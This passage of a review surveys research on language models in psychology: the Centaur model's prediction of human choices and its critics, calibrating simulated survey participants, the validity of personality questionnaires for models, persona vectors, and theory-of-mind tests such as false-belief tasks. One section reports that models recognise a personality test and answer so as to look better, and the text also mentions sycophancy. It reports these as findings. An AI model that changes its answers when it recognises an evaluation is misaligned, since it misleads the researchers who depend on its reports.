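| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

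The first two experiments closely resemble ones in Psych-101, which contains the spaceship version of the two-step task and slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three. Centaur improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which was a new subject, but its score of 1.65 means that it typically gave people's answers a probability of only about 19 percent.

Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on some tasks with its own earlier choices in the text instead of a person's. In the horizon task, it showed about as much directed exploration as people do. Training on human choices had produced a behaviour that GPT-3 lacked. However, Psych-101 included the horizon task, so Centaur's training data contained many examples of people exploring in this setting.

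### Predicting choices without a task

Centaur can also predict choices when the text no longer explains what the participants were doing. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. One version had no instructions, another kept only the sequence of earlier choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to output J at every choice.

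Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without the instructions or with the misleading order. Given only the earlier choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate choices. Xie and Zhu had reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), and also found that Centaur did worse than cognitive models on some other tasks without the earlier choices.

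The misleading instruction is the least convincing of Liu and Ding's tests. Centaur learned to predict what participants do, and if a participant has been ignoring an instruction, the best prediction is that they will keep ignoring it. The test with only earlier choices is more damaging, because nobody could work out the task from a string of letters. On two tasks, Centaur could therefore beat the cognitive models by using habits that those models predicted poorly. Repeating and alternating choices are real human habits, so predicting them is legitimate, but they reveal little about how people solve the task.

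*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) states the objection more exactly. In its strongest form, earlier choices *C* contain everything useful for predicting the next one, so that the instructions *I*, the stimuli *S* and the feedback *F* add nothing:

P(next choice | *I*, *S*, *F*, *C*) = P(next choice | *C*)

Liu and Ding's results count against this version, because Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text than in any altered condition. A weaker version is that Centaur uses the layout of the text, such as where choices and rewards appear, but not what the statements mean. Neither critique could test this, since both removed whole parts of the text instead of changing their content, and each covered only four experiments.

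The Centaur team does not seem to have published a reply. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the team had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's study by publication. It also points out that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success with new participants and new experiments. The new participants probably share the habits of the old ones, so the success with new experiments is a better defence, though a tendency to repeat choices could carry over to those too. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that the critics had not refuted the broader programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

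Other critics tested Centaur on basic human limits. People can usually repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, but O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that Centaur recalled far more and gave superhuman reaction times. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Yet Binz and colleagues had found that people took longer to make choices that Centaur predicted with less certainty. A model can evidently contain information about human reaction times without sharing the limits that cause them.

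### Prediction and explanation

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even if Centaur matched human behaviour perfectly, psychologists would still have no explanation of that behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly objects that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism in terms that apply to people.

Work on Centaur has shown one way a good predictor can help with explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. Researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe people's strategy in words, and turned its answer into a simple rule: choose the product with more positive ratings, and use the most reliable expert to break a tie. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had followed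 a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and a psychologist can read it and test it on new participants.

### When simulations are evidence about people

Silicon sampling has a more practical aim, since simulated participants cost less than real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines when silicon sampling can support conclusions about people. Researchers often show that a model matches people in some experiments and assume that it will also match them in related ones. The claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment expressible in natural language is an especially broad version of this assumption.

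One large comparison covered 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures held for the same model, a significant result in a simulation would be almost no evidence of whether people show the effect.

Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration for studies that test a hypothesis. Researchers put the same questions to a sample of people and to the model, measure the model's error and use it to correct a larger set of simulated answers. In a simple version,

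corrected average = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

Suppose people in the sample give an average rating of 5.0 and the model gives 5.6 for the same questions, which is 0.6 too high. If the model's average over 10,000 further simulated participants is 5.5, the corrected estimate is 5.5 − 0.6 = 4.9. The correction works only if the error is the same in both sets, which requires a suitable sample of real people. It also doesn't explain why people answer as they do.

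Matching answers are not enough to support claims about process, because different processes can produce the same outcome. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, call this equifinality and give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They recommend changing the conditions to see where behaviour diverges. In one robotics study they cite, a simple controller that ignored its sensors moved about as well as trained ones. The difference showed only when the sensors became unreliable, which made the trained controllers worse but did not affect the simple one.

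Language models present an extra difficulty, since their training text describes how people behave. A model can give human-like answers by extrapolating from those descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, contrast this with experiments in which rats that receive inescapable shocks later fail to escape avoidable ones. The rats have read nothing about helplessness. (This is Marc-André Schulz, not the Eric Schulz who worked on Centaur.)

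Schulz and Scheuber set three requirements for using a machine's state as evidence about a psychiatric process in people. Researchers must show that what happened to the machine caused the change in its state, rule out explanations other than a process shared with people, and show that the change fits one theory of that process better than its rivals. They audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None had ruled out extrapolation from training text, and the three that tested a theory against its rivals had inconclusive results. They suggest that, until better evidence exists, researchers treat a language model's response to a simulated therapy as a forecast of how patients would respond.

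Centaur's predictions are forecasts in the same sense. It learned from records of human choices, so it should match new choices whether or not it arrives at them as people do. The model is public, so researchers could look inside it for more direct evidence of how it makes choices. In the horizon task, they could search Centaur's activations for an estimate of how uncertain each slot machine's payout is, then lower that estimate for the less familiar machine. If Centaur explores for the reason psychologists think people do, it should then choose that machine less often.

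## Giving personality tests to language models

Psych-101, the dataset used to fine-tune Centaur, mostly recorded people's choices, whereas a personality questionnaire asks people to describe themselves so that psychologists can estimate their traits. Researchers have given such questionnaires to many language models, and one study reported that GPT models scored higher than people on psychopathy and other "dark" traits. That result is alarming only if the questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

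Most of this research uses the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress). A respondent rates statements, called items, on a scale, usually from 1 to 5. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things", raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", lowers it.

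### Traits as hidden variables

In psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, a trait is a hidden variable that researchers infer from correlated answers. People who call themselves talkative also tend to feel comfortable around others, and a shared trait, extraversion, would explain why. In the simplest factor model, person *i*'s answer to item *j* is

*x*ᵢⱼ = λⱼ θᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the strength of the trait in that person, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and εᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the answer. If the answers and the trait are on standardised scales and the ε terms are unrelated, the correlation between items *j* and *k* is λⱼλₖ. Items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. A reverse-keyed item has a negative loading, so it should correlate negatively with forward-keyed ones.

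Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. In human answers to a Big Five questionnaire, it finds five groups of items, each of which loads mainly on its own factor. A questionnaire that measures the same traits in language models should produce the same groups. A stricter requirement is measurement invariance, which Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define in essence as

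P(answers | trait, group) = P(answers | trait)

Two respondents with the same level of a trait should be equally likely to give any given set of answers, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists test for this even when they adapt a questionnaire from one human population to another.

Reliability, the consistency of a test's results, is easier to establish. The usual measure for a scale of *k* items is Cronbach's alpha:

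α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers generally accept values above 0.7. But items can also rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the trait.

### Evidence that the scores are valid

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the most thorough case in favour. They needed many sets of answers from each model to calculate correlations, so they combined 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the rating scale into 1,250 prompts. They presented each item separately and counted the rating with the highest probability as the model's answer.

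Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Scores for the same trait should correlate strongly across the two questionnaires (convergent validity), and scores for different traits should correlate much less (discriminant validity). For discriminant validity, they looked for a gap of at least 0.40 between the same-trait and different-trait correlations.

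| Model | Trained to follow instructions? | Average correlation for the same trait | Gap to other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (62 billion weights) | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM (8 billion) | Yes | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM (62 billion) | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM (540 billion) | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Instruct (7 billion) | Yes | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

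Models without instruction training failed, and larger models generally did better. In the better models, personality scores also correlated with scores on other questionnaires roughly as they do in people. For example, higher agreeableness went with lower aggression.

Prompts could also change the scores. The researchers described a character with adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent", adding words like "extremely" to create nine levels of each trait. The scores of the largest Flan-PaLM differed by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest levels. Four models then wrote social media posts as these characters, and software estimated personality from the text. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

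The comparison with people is skewed in the models' favor, because the same description of a character produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts. A model told to be extremely talkative can call itself talkative and then write talkative posts. This match is good evidence that the questionnaire detects the character in the prompt, but not that the model had the trait beforehand. *MindShift* (2025) has the same limitation. It reports that large models' scores on the MMPI, a clinical questionnaire, moved at least 95 percent of the time in the direction the prompt suggested, and treats this as evidence that the test is valid for them.

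### Cognitive phantoms

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) looked in models' answers for the factors found in people's answers and did not find them. They gave 365 people and three GPT models a questionnaire on six personality traits and another on dark traits. Each model answered about 400 times, with varying randomness in its choice of words.

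The people's answers to the six-trait questionnaire mostly formed the expected groups, though with an extra factor. The factors in GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers were largely arbitrary, and the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever their subject. A newer version of GPT-4 always gave the same answer to some items, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark traits questionnaire, neither GPT-3.5's nor GPT-4's answers met the minimum conditions for factor analysis. Memorised answers can't be the reason, because that questionnaire came out after both models' training data ended.

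GPT-3.5's scores for honesty and humility rose along with its scores for psychopathy (a correlation of 0.41), whereas in people one falls as the other rises (−0.57). Peereboom and colleagues conclude that such scores may describe "cognitive phantoms", traits that do not exist in the model. Average scores alone would have suggested a safety problem, because GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on "sadistic cruelty".

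But the 400 sets of answers from a model differed only by chance. Asking one person the same questions 400 times would not reveal the five or six factors either, because those factors describe how people differ from one another. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a model is more like a population or an individual, and that researchers can't validate a questionnaire on one individual.

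Sühr and colleagues had partly avoided this problem by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a set of 100 characters to play. None of the models reproduced the five human factors, though GPT-4 showed some signs of them. Alpha was still high, at 0.94 for Llama 2 in one condition, so a researcher who checked only reliability would have noticed nothing wrong.

Serapio-García and colleagues considered factor analysis unsuitable for their data because many prompts reused the same biographies, but they ran one as an exploratory check. In the largest Flan-PaLM model and GPT-4o, more than 72 percent of items loaded on the expected factor, compared with less than 45 percent in two weaker models. A capable model playing many characters therefore partly reproduces the factor structure found in humans.

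### Agreeing with an item and its reverse

Sühr and colleagues also found that models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much this matters by adding a response bias to the factor model:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(θᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + εᵢⱼ

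The middle of the scale is *m*, and *k*ⱼ is 1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The bias *b*ᵢ shifts every answer in the same direction, but the trait shifts answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, so researchers can separate the trait from the bias. Half the difference between the average answers to the two kinds of item gives the trait's distance from the midpoint, and half the sum of those averages, minus *m*, gives the bias. The table uses made-up averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

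| Average on forward items | Average on reverse items | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give the first two respondents the same score, although only one of them has a high level of the trait.

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, without asking them to play a character. Each model counted as one respondent. If ρ is the correlation between respondents' averages on the two kinds of item, the bias accounts for

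(1 + ρ)/2

of the systematic differences between respondents. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in almost 21,000 people and +0.68 in the models, so the bias accounts for 9 percent of the differences between people and 84 percent of those between models. Across the Big Five, the figures were 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models.

A questionnaire's apparent reliability in models depended almost entirely on how few reversed items it had. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the consistency of models' answers was −0.95. Alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced scales.

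The bias was smaller in the commercial models but did not disappear. Some models favoured high ratings and others low ones, so a habit of pleasing the user can't fully explain the bias. Because the percentages describe differences between models, they would also be high if all 56 had nearly the same personality. They are strong evidence against ranking models by their scores, but weaker evidence that no model has stable tendencies.

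### Answering to look good

Reversed items don't remove every distortion. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues varied how many questions from a 100-item Big Five test they put in each prompt. When they raised the number from 1 to 20, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, and its scores rose for the other four traits, which people admire more. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, which is very large.

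This is probably because the models recognize a personality test when they see several of its questions together. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source more than 90 percent of the time from five questions. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once. Rewording the items made little difference, but reversing all of them roughly halved the effect.

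Meyer and colleagues presented each personality item separately, so they would have missed most of this effect. Their method would also count the effect as part of the trait, because a model whose answers are skewed towards looking calm would agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things". Even a score without response bias may therefore reflect how a model answers when it recognises a test.

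### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Psychologists value traits partly because they help predict what people do. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire scores of 12 models with their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model is told that some of 32 cards carry penalties and decides how many to turn over. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers record whether it switches to the user's view.

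Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of these were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82 percent of its links were in the human direction. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness they reported but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to the user.

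The tasks are very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the results with social media posts. A model can write a post in character, and a prompt that describes the character affects almost every sentence. Choosing how many cards to turn over has little to do with style. The questionnaire may therefore predict how a model will sound under a given prompt much better than it predicts what the model will decide.

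### What the "AI Psychometrics" study tests

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reach a favourable verdict on psychological questionnaires for models, but they did not test personality. Their 13 items ask about product recommendations on Amazon: whether they are useful, whether they are easy to use and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 248 people on four kinds of validity:

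- For convergent validity, items about the same thing had to go together. All the models passed except Llama 2.
- For discriminant validity, each group of items had to be distinct from the others, and all four models passed.
- For predictive validity, usefulness and ease of use had to predict the intention to buy. They explained 60 percent of the variation in people's intentions, 44 percent in GPT-4o's and 18 percent in GPT-3.5's.
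- For external validity, the relationships had to resemble those in people. Li and colleagues accepted any significant positive link, so all the models passed. But ease of use mattered far more than usefulness to people, and the order was reversed in every model.

"Predictive" here means that some questionnaire answers predict others, which is a much easier test than predicting behaviour. All 13 items are also forward-keyed, and Meyer and colleagues found that bias can look like reliability in questionnaires designed this way. To get varied answers, Li and colleagues chose the first answer at random and showed the model all its earlier answers before each new question. A model that just gave answers similar to its earlier ones would produce correlated answers without any underlying attitude.

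### Persona vectors

A different approach is to look for traits in a model's activations. In 2025, Chen and co-authors at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. *PERSONA* (2026), which applies the method to the Big Five, describes how to find one:

1. From a description of the trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposing instructions, 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a guide for scoring answers from 0 to 100.
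2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, while the researchers record its activations. They keep the other half of the questions for testing.
3. The researchers average the activations for each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other.

If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the activations for answers with and without the trait, the persona vector is

*v* = average(*h*⁺) − average(*h*⁻)

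To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream as the model generates text:

*h*_new = *h* + α*v*

Here α is a strength, unrelated to Cronbach's alpha. Suppose the averages are (3, 1) for agreeable answers and (1, 2) for disagreeable ones, so *v* is (2, −1). With a strength of 0.5, activations of (2, 2) become (3, 1.5), which is closer to the agreeable average. A negative strength suppresses the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers can also monitor how far activations lie in the direction of *v* without changing them.

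*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the method to altruism in Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, and reports that a vector at layer 20 of 28 has stable and interpretable effects. But *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) finds that Big Five vectors detect traits better than they control them. The vectors' effects depended strongly on context, and explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode them.

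Unlike a questionnaire, steering can provide causal evidence. If adding a vector makes a model more altruistic and adding a random vector of the same length doesn't, the vector's direction affects the behaviour. Reading traits from activations also avoids the bias towards high or low ratings, because the model doesn't have to choose a number. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates Big Five scores this way, using positive, negative and neutral prompts as reference points.

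None of this shows that the direction represents the human trait. The instructions, questions and scoring guide all come from one description, so they all rely on its definition of agreeableness. The procedure would produce a vector for almost any description, including one that combined two unrelated habits. Finding a vector also doesn't show that the model has the trait when nobody prompts or steers it.

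Finding a vector for each of the Big Five also doesn't show that a model's behaviour varies along five separate dimensions. *PERSONA* treats its vectors as independent building blocks, but *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites research by Bhandari and co-authors in which the Big Five directions overlapped. Some overlap would be human-like, since the traits are weakly correlated in people too. A better test would be whether the vectors predict a model's behaviour on tasks like those Han and colleagues used, where the questionnaires failed to predict it.

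### A score for a model and a prompt

Much of the dispute comes from different ideas of who is taking the test.

| Study | What counts as one respondent | Why respondents differ |
|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | A model with one of 1,250 prompts | Biographies and wording |
| Sühr and colleagues | A model playing one of 100 characters | Descriptions of the characters |
| Peereboom and colleagues | One run of a model | Chance |
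| Meyer and colleagues | A model in its default state | Differences between models |

A capable model can play many characters consistently enough for a questionnaire to distinguish them. But its own repeated answers form no meaningful factors, and its differences from other models are mostly response bias. The simplest interpretation is that a score describes a model under a given prompt, not the model in general. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the peer-reviewed version of Serapio-García and colleagues' paper, comes close to this view by limiting its claim to some models "under specific prompting configurations". In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García said that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

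People can also answer a questionnaire as somebody else, but psychologists would not treat the result as a measure of the respondent's own personality. It is less clear which of a model's answers would count as its own. The best candidate is the model's default behaviour, which Meyer and colleagues consider the most relevant to how people use the model. Post-training makes that behaviour more uniform. Han and colleagues found that instruction-trained models scored higher on openness and lower on neuroticism in questionnaires than the same models before that training, and that their Big Five scores varied 40 percent less.

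Even a default score depends on how researchers obtain it. Putting 20 questions in GPT-4's prompt instead of one lowered its neuroticism score from average to remarkably low. *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 studies that gave psychological tests to models and found that many were impossible to reproduce. Anyone who publishes a neuroticism score for a chatbot should at least report the full prompt, the number of questions in it and the share of reversed items.

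## Do models understand false beliefs?

Unlike a personality questionnaire, the false-belief task has correct answers, which removes one difficulty in interpreting a model's score. Researchers have studied the task in the order Trott suggested for LLMology, first behaviour and then mechanism.

### The marble in the basket

In the best-known version of the task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back?

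Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know about the move. Three-year-olds often say "the box", where they know the marble is. To answer correctly, a child has to keep what Sally believes separate from what is true. Psychologists therefore treat success as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know, believe and want. Another version of the test uses a misleading container, such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The question is what someone who has only read the label will think is inside.

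Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn that a system can pass a test without having the ability being tested. In the mirror test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by touching its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever its camera detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising its reflection. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it arrives at them by the same kind of computation. They think much of the dispute about models comes from confusing these two questions.

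### How far language alone took GPT-3

Some psychologists think that children learn to reason about beliefs partly from language, including words like "know" and sentences like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". Others put more weight on innate abilities or social experience. A model trained on text has neither, which makes it a good test of the first view.

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, tested GPT-3 on 192 new passages made by varying 12 stories. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna later moves it to a basket. Sean watches her in half of the versions and is out of the room in the rest. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence, either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". Every passage mentions both places twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came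 last, so a model could not succeed just by repeating the place mentioned last or most often.

For each passage, they computed

log-odds = ln P(box) − ln P(basket)

A positive value means GPT-3 favours the box, where Sean left the book. The box is the correct answer only if Sean didn't see the book being moved. The researchers also had 1,156 people each read one passage and fill in its last word.

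| Respondents | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 74.5% |
| People who passed the attention checks | 82.7% |
| All people who named one of the two places | 73.1% |

GPT-3's responses clearly depended on what Sean had seen, though less than attentive people's did. Whether Sean had seen the move still helped predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for GPT-3's log-odds. They concluded that exposure to language can explain some, but not all, of the human ability.

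GPT-3 did about as well as people if we include the 513 people the researchers excluded. These people had failed to say where the object was at the beginning and end of the story. The researchers had planned this rule in advance, and most of the people excluded had probably not read carefully, since three-quarters of the wrong answers to these questions named neither place.

GPT-3's score is also an imperfect measure of what language alone can teach. Its developers had trained this version to follow instructions. An equally large version without that training got only 60.4 percent right when it had to produce the missing word itself, and even that version was trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard.

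### The claim that theory of mind had emerged

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, published in early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of models. The first large GPT-3 solved about 40 percent, and a version from January 2022 solved 70 percent, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds. The newest version, davinci-003, solved 90 percent. Nobody had designed the models to do this, so Kosinski suggested that the ability had appeared as a by-product of learning language, which often describes characters with different beliefs.

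A model could pass these tasks by assuming that the main character is always wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), a revised version of the paper, therefore added to each task three stories in which the character's belief is true. In the popcorn example, Sam looks into the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells Sam what is inside. Each story also had a reversed version, with chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn". To solve one task, a model had to answer 16 prompts correctly across eight stories.

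Davinci-003's score fell from 90 to 60 percent when Kosinski corrected flaws in the stories, and to 20 percent with the new controls. GPT-4's fell only from 95 to 75 percent. Under the stricter scoring, a model is very unlikely to solve a task by guessing, but occasional mistakes also lower its score sharply. If a model answered 90 percent of prompts correctly and its errors were random, it would solve only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 percent, of the tasks. Davinci-003's 20 percent could therefore reflect anything from frequent scattered errors to complete failure on one kind of story.

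Kosinski compared GPT-4 to six-year-olds using averages from 178 earlier studies of children. Those children took different tests that were scored more leniently, so his comparison is much rougher than that of Trott and colleagues, who gave people and GPT-3 the same passages.

### The transparent bag

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied to Kosinski's first version by changing two of its stories. One was about Sam and the bag of popcorn. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Ullman expected anyone who can reason about beliefs to still answer correctly after the changes, but davinci-003 kept giving the answer that had been right for the original story.

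| Change to the story | Davinci-003's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 98% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 87% |
| John returns to find both containers transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first container | 94% |
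| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, the sensible conclusion is that it has memorised answers, not that it has almost learned to multiply.

Kosinski objected that eight examples based on two of the 40 tasks give little evidence of how often a model fails. Davinci-003 might also have failed because it did not understand transparency, just as a child can fail an intelligence test because they don't know what a regatta is. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to find out where models go wrong. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees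 a transparent container will recognise its contents.

This only partly supports Kosinski, because working out what a person knows from what they can see is a basic part of theory of mind. GPT-3 could do this to some extent when Trott and colleagues wrote that Sean "watches" Anna move the book. It seems to have done worse when it had to infer from the bag's material what Sam could see.

Davinci-003's answers also depended on details unrelated to belief. With the transparent bag, it correctly completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn". Ullman had first reported an error here too, then traced it to an extra space in the prompt. A single prompt is therefore weak evidence of either success or failure.

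GPT-4 passed Kosinski's controls for the popcorn story, including the one with the helpful cousin, which closely resembles Ullman's story about a friend. This is real progress, but Hu and colleagues point out that companies keep updating closed models, so a published test item may soon become training data. Ullman foresaw this and chose not to release a large set of variations. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) think developers had probably trained newer models on such tasks, and they propose tests with an entirely new structure, not just new names and objects.

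### People fail the altered stories too

Ullman tested no people on the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave similar alterations to 757 people as well as to models. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed half of the alterations.

People make systematic mistakes on altered stories too, but nobody would conclude that they have no theory of mind. They may have skimmed the stories, expected the familiar ending or overlooked the transparent container. A model's mistakes could also have causes other than a lack of the ability, so failure on an altered story isn't enough to show that a person or a model lacks theory of mind. Pang and colleagues suggest that if a model wrongly infers a false belief when a container is transparent, this indicates that it was trained on the task.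 The human results weaken that argument, because people can evidently make mistakes on altered stories without such training.

Ullman defends treating people and models differently. Psychologists know more about children than their test answers, including that children learn from far less language than models do. The same test could therefore be valid for children but not for models. This is a reasonable reason for caution, but it depends on how models are built and trained, so it would apply even to a model that answered every altered story correctly.

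The main part of the study by Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with people on five kinds of test, using both new and published items. All three models were almost perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and stories about situations such as misdirection. It did worse than people only on faux pas, in which someone unknowingly says something hurtful. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them.

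GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't say. When they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. It could evidently draw the inference but usually didn't state it when asked directly, a difference between competence and performance. Llama 2 scored higher than people on the original faux pas questions, but this was because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know. It gave that answer about as often when the story implied that the speaker did know as when the story gave no clue.

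Strachan and colleagues suggest that false-belief stories may also be easier for models than for people, because a person has to set aside their own knowledge of where the marble is. A model without its own viewpoint may have nothing to set aside, so its success would not show the same thing as a child's.

### Predicting an opponent

In all these tests, the model comments on other people's beliefs without taking part in the situation. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play games that reward predicting another player. They ran versions of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,099 times in total and compared the results with those of 251 people.

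In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Models and people played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program that adapted to their choices. A simple player repeats whichever choice has given good results. A better player uses past inspections to predict what the employer will do. An even better one also considers how its own choices influence the employer. After shirking for several rounds, it works because it predicts that the employer will expect more shirking and inspect.

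With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in about 99 percent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95 percent, and both earned much less than people. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average earnings rose from 18.5 to 27.8 cents per round, about what people earned. Without this instruction, GPT-5 did about as well as people. Of the formulas the researchers fitted to the choices, the one that includes the player's own influence best predicted the choices of people, GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the extra instruction.

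The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three increasingly sophisticated programs. GPT-5 and DeepSeek were the only models that played. Against the more sophisticated programs, people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse. GPT-5 improved, and it did better than people against all three.

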